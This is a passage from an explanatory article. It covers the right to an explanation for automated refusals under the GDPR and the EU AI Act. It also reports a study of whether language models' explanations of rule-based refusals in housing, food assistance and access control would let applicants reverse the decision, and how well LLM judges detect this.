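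According to the Court, the main purpose of this right is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. This affects which counterfactuals are useful. If CK learned that she would have passed if she were a man, that might be her best argument in a complaint, but she couldn't use it to improve her next application. Someone who wants to apply again needs to know about facts she can change.

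### Trade secrets and the AI Act

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

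The same procedure applies to other people's data, so an authority could examine the 25 comparison cases even if CK couldn't. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* notes that customers still have no direct right to the protected information. Someone in CK's position may therefore have to rely on an official to check whether the explanation is true.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives a right to an explanation to people significantly affected by a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. High-risk systems include those for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits.

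It is unclear whether this right applies yet. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to the privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amended text, available in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right already applies.

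A refused borrower may be unable to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps for some time after that, for two reasons. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts systems that were on the market before the postponed date, unless they change significantly afterwards or are meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030. Read literally, this exempts any private lender's current system for now. The borrower can already use the GDPR, as CK did.

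### Two bars to public housing

The counterfactual that the Court suggested has an advantage over a list of reasons because, if it is true, someone with the different data it describes would have been approved. A reason for refusal can be true even if fixing the problem it names would not have led to approval.

In an example from Arunkumar V, a family applies for public housing in the United States. It has net assets of more than $100,000 and also owns a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact alone bars admission. Google's language model Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application in its prompt, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation.

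| What the family changes | Assets over the limit | Owns a suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | refused |
| Assets only | no | yes | refused |
| Home only | yes | no | refused |
| Both | no | no | admitted |

The explanation is true, but a family that acted on it would be refused again because of the home. Removing either fact alone does not change the result, as with the two interchangeable words in the film review.

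The family's position could be worse than the table shows. If it sold the home to remove one bar, the proceeds would add to its savings and might make the other bar harder to remove.

A separate set of rules made this decision, and the language model only put it into words. The prompt contained everything needed for a complete explanation, so it doesn't matter here whether models can report their own reasoning.

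### When one reason is enough

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. The request must stay the same because a student who wants one kind of grant doesn't get it by applying for another.

Under this definition, a reason is a set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are, with no fact that could be left out. The family has two reasons, each a single fact. A reason can also contain several facts. Under the food assistance rules, for example, one reason is that the applicant is studying at least half-time and has no student exemption, since neither fact is enough alone.

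An explanation is recourse-valid only if it cites at least one fact from every reason. If it omits a reason entirely, the person will still be refused whatever they do about the cited facts, because the facts in the omitted reason stay the same and together guarantee a refusal.

Citing at least one fact from every complete reason for a refusal is also enough to ensure that some change to the cited facts could reverse it. Otherwise, the remaining facts would guarantee a refusal by themselves. They would then contain a complete reason with no cited facts, which contradicts the assumption that every complete reason includes a cited fact.

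One complete reason is therefore enough if it shares a fact with each of the others. In one of the study's systems, which controls access to shared code, whenever a refusal has two or more reasons, they all include the user's role, so a new role can resolve them all. In the other six systems, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of such refusals.

The study counted every possible combination of facts equally, so those percentages don't describe real applicants. Under the housing rules, 2,292 of the 2,304 combinations led to a refusal, but most families who apply for public housing presumably don't have several disqualifying facts at once.

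### How often the models' explanations would have worked

The experiment used seven rule systems. Four control access to documents, code or computing resources, and three set eligibility for American food assistance, student aid and public housing. Twenty language models received the facts, the rules and the decision, and had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model then listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. On 200 explanations an author also labelled by hand, the two sets of labels led to the same verdict 95% of the time.

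The main test used 210 refusals that each had several reasons. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, the person would still have been refused however she changed the cited facts. The figure was 79% for Gemma-3-12B and 1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Explanations that gave one reason in full were recourse-valid 49% of the time, about the same as those that gave no reason in full (48%), compared with 75% for those that gave two or more. An explanation without a complete reason can still be recourse-valid if it mentions one fact from each reason, such as the applicant's studies but not her lack of an exemption.

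Stronger models did much better. The five leading commercial models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of these refusals. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44% to 97%, and smaller ones in 23% to 70%. When four of the open models were allowed to reason before answering, their range rose from 40–77% to 89–99%.

The number of reasons also made a large difference. The table shows the average share of explanations that gave recourse.

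| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning | Leading commercial models | Facts in the smallest change that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

Even the leading models failed about one time in six when a refusal had four or more reasons, although only 34 refusals were in that group. In those cases, the person had to change at least 4.5 facts on average. A letter that stopped at four reasons, as US guidance on credit refusals suggests, would often leave out something the person needed.

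The small models also chose badly among the true facts. Picking the same number of facts at random from those that belonged to some reason would have given recourse more often than any of the 11 small models did, by up to 26 percentage points. This is probably because the models tended to explain one rule thoroughly, while random picks are spread across several rules.

Some refusals can't be reversed by anything the applicant could reasonably do. If facts such as citizenship stay fixed, 45% of the refusals with several reasons had no solution under the food assistance rules, and 86% had none under the housing rules. These shares also count every combination equally. For these refusals, the most useful explanation would be that no change will help, which could save the applicant from trying again. The study didn't measure whether the models ever wrote this.

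### Asking a judge the right question

A housing agency might use a second language model to check explanations before sending them. Arunkumar V had three models judge 2,800 explanations each. The models received the facts, the rules and the explanation, and had to give several ratings from 1 to 5, including one for whether the reasons were true and one for whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts given as reasons.

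The table shows how well each rating identified the explanations that gave recourse. As before, an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUC, "Are the reasons true?" | AUC, "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The first question hardly helped, even with the best judge. The judges may not be at fault, because a reason can be true and still not be enough. An exact check of whether an explanation included a reason that applied did no better. For the small models, this check had an AUC of 0.93 on refusals with one reason and 0.49 on refusals with several.

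The second question worked very well with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. Its prompt contained everything needed to work out the answer, which was not the case when GPT-5.4 rated SHAP explanations. But Qwen3.8-27B did much worse with the same prompt, so an agency would need to test a judge before relying on it. An agency whose rules are written as a program can avoid this problem by changing the cited facts and running the program again.

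### Better prompts and better information

All 14 open models that had given recourse less than 90% of the time did so more often when one added sentence asked them to name every rule that caused the refusal. Gemma-3-12B went from 23% to 84%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 31% to 55%. The leading models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. The small models' explanations grew from an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6, and most of these models also cited more facts unrelated to the refusal.

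When Arunkumar V asked three small models what the refused person should change, the results stayed within 6 points of the original ones. The models proposed a specific change in 81% to 86% of explanations, but following the proposals exactly would have reversed only 17% to 21% of the refusals.

Recourse validity is a lenient measure because it counts an explanation as a success if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation doesn't suggest. When 13 models wrote directly to the person, at any length, 37% to 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but the advice worked as written in only 8% to 56%.

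The most effective approach was to have a program work out all the reasons and put them in the prompt. The three small models then only had to write the explanation, and they gave recourse 95% of the time on average.

Withholding the rules from a language model can make its explanations much less useful. Gemma-4-31B gave recourse in 97% of cases with the rules and 58% without them. On the housing applications, the rate fell from 100% to 15%. If a company shows a language model only an application and the word "refused", the model has to guess the reasons. The explanation may still read well, because a model can easily guess that a family with a lot of money was refused for that reason.

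In the study, language models played the applicants, and no people took part. When the models saw only one reason, the changes they chose dealt with every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. When they saw all the reasons, the figure was 11% to 96%, depending on the model. People might do better or worse, but someone who sees one reason has no way of knowing that there are others. A letter that can't list every reason could at least mention that there are more.

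### From rules to scores

The 37% figure doesn't apply to credit scores, because a good payment history can make up for large debts in a scorecard, whereas nothing makes up for owning a suitable home under the housing rules. But the definition of recourse validity works for any model that someone can run on changed data.

Take the applicant in the earlier scorecard example, who was 35 points short of the cut-off, and suppose that these are the most points anyone can get:

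| Feature | Applicant's points | Maximum | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Debt | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 20 |

She would have to change at least two features to gain 35 points, and any two would be enough. A letter that listed only her debt would give a true reason but wouldn't tell her how to gain those points.

The rule about touching every reason gives the same answer. Her payment history and debt together guarantee a refusal, because even the maximum for length of credit history would bring her total to 85. The other two pairs also guarantee a refusal, with totals of at most 90 and 95. A letter has to cite at least two features to touch all three pairs, and any two are enough.

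If she were only 20 points short, improving any one of the features would be enough. A single reason is therefore most likely to help people who just missed the cut-off. With a scorecard, a lender can check a letter by adding up the points the applicant could gain on the features it lists and comparing the total with the shortfall.

Lenders that choose reasons by comparing an applicant with an average don't make this check. Arunkumar V cites two papers that criticise such lists of reasons. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the lists assume people can change one feature at a time, which is often as unrealistic as it is for counterfactuals. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, find that the lists often include features that can't alter the decision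 when changed.

Lists of reasons can still be useful. Arunkumar V also cites user studies by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in which refusals had a single reason and a list helped people obtain recourse as often as a counterfactual did. Lists cause problems when an applicant has to change several things and the letter mentions only some of them.

With more complicated models, a letter can pass the recourse validity test when it should fail. The support vector machine in the earlier loan example would have approved the applicant if her debt had risen from 0.73 to 2.00. A letter that cited debt would pass because of that change alone, even if no reduction in her debt could have helped. A lender that checks its letters this way should count only changes it would be willing to recommend.
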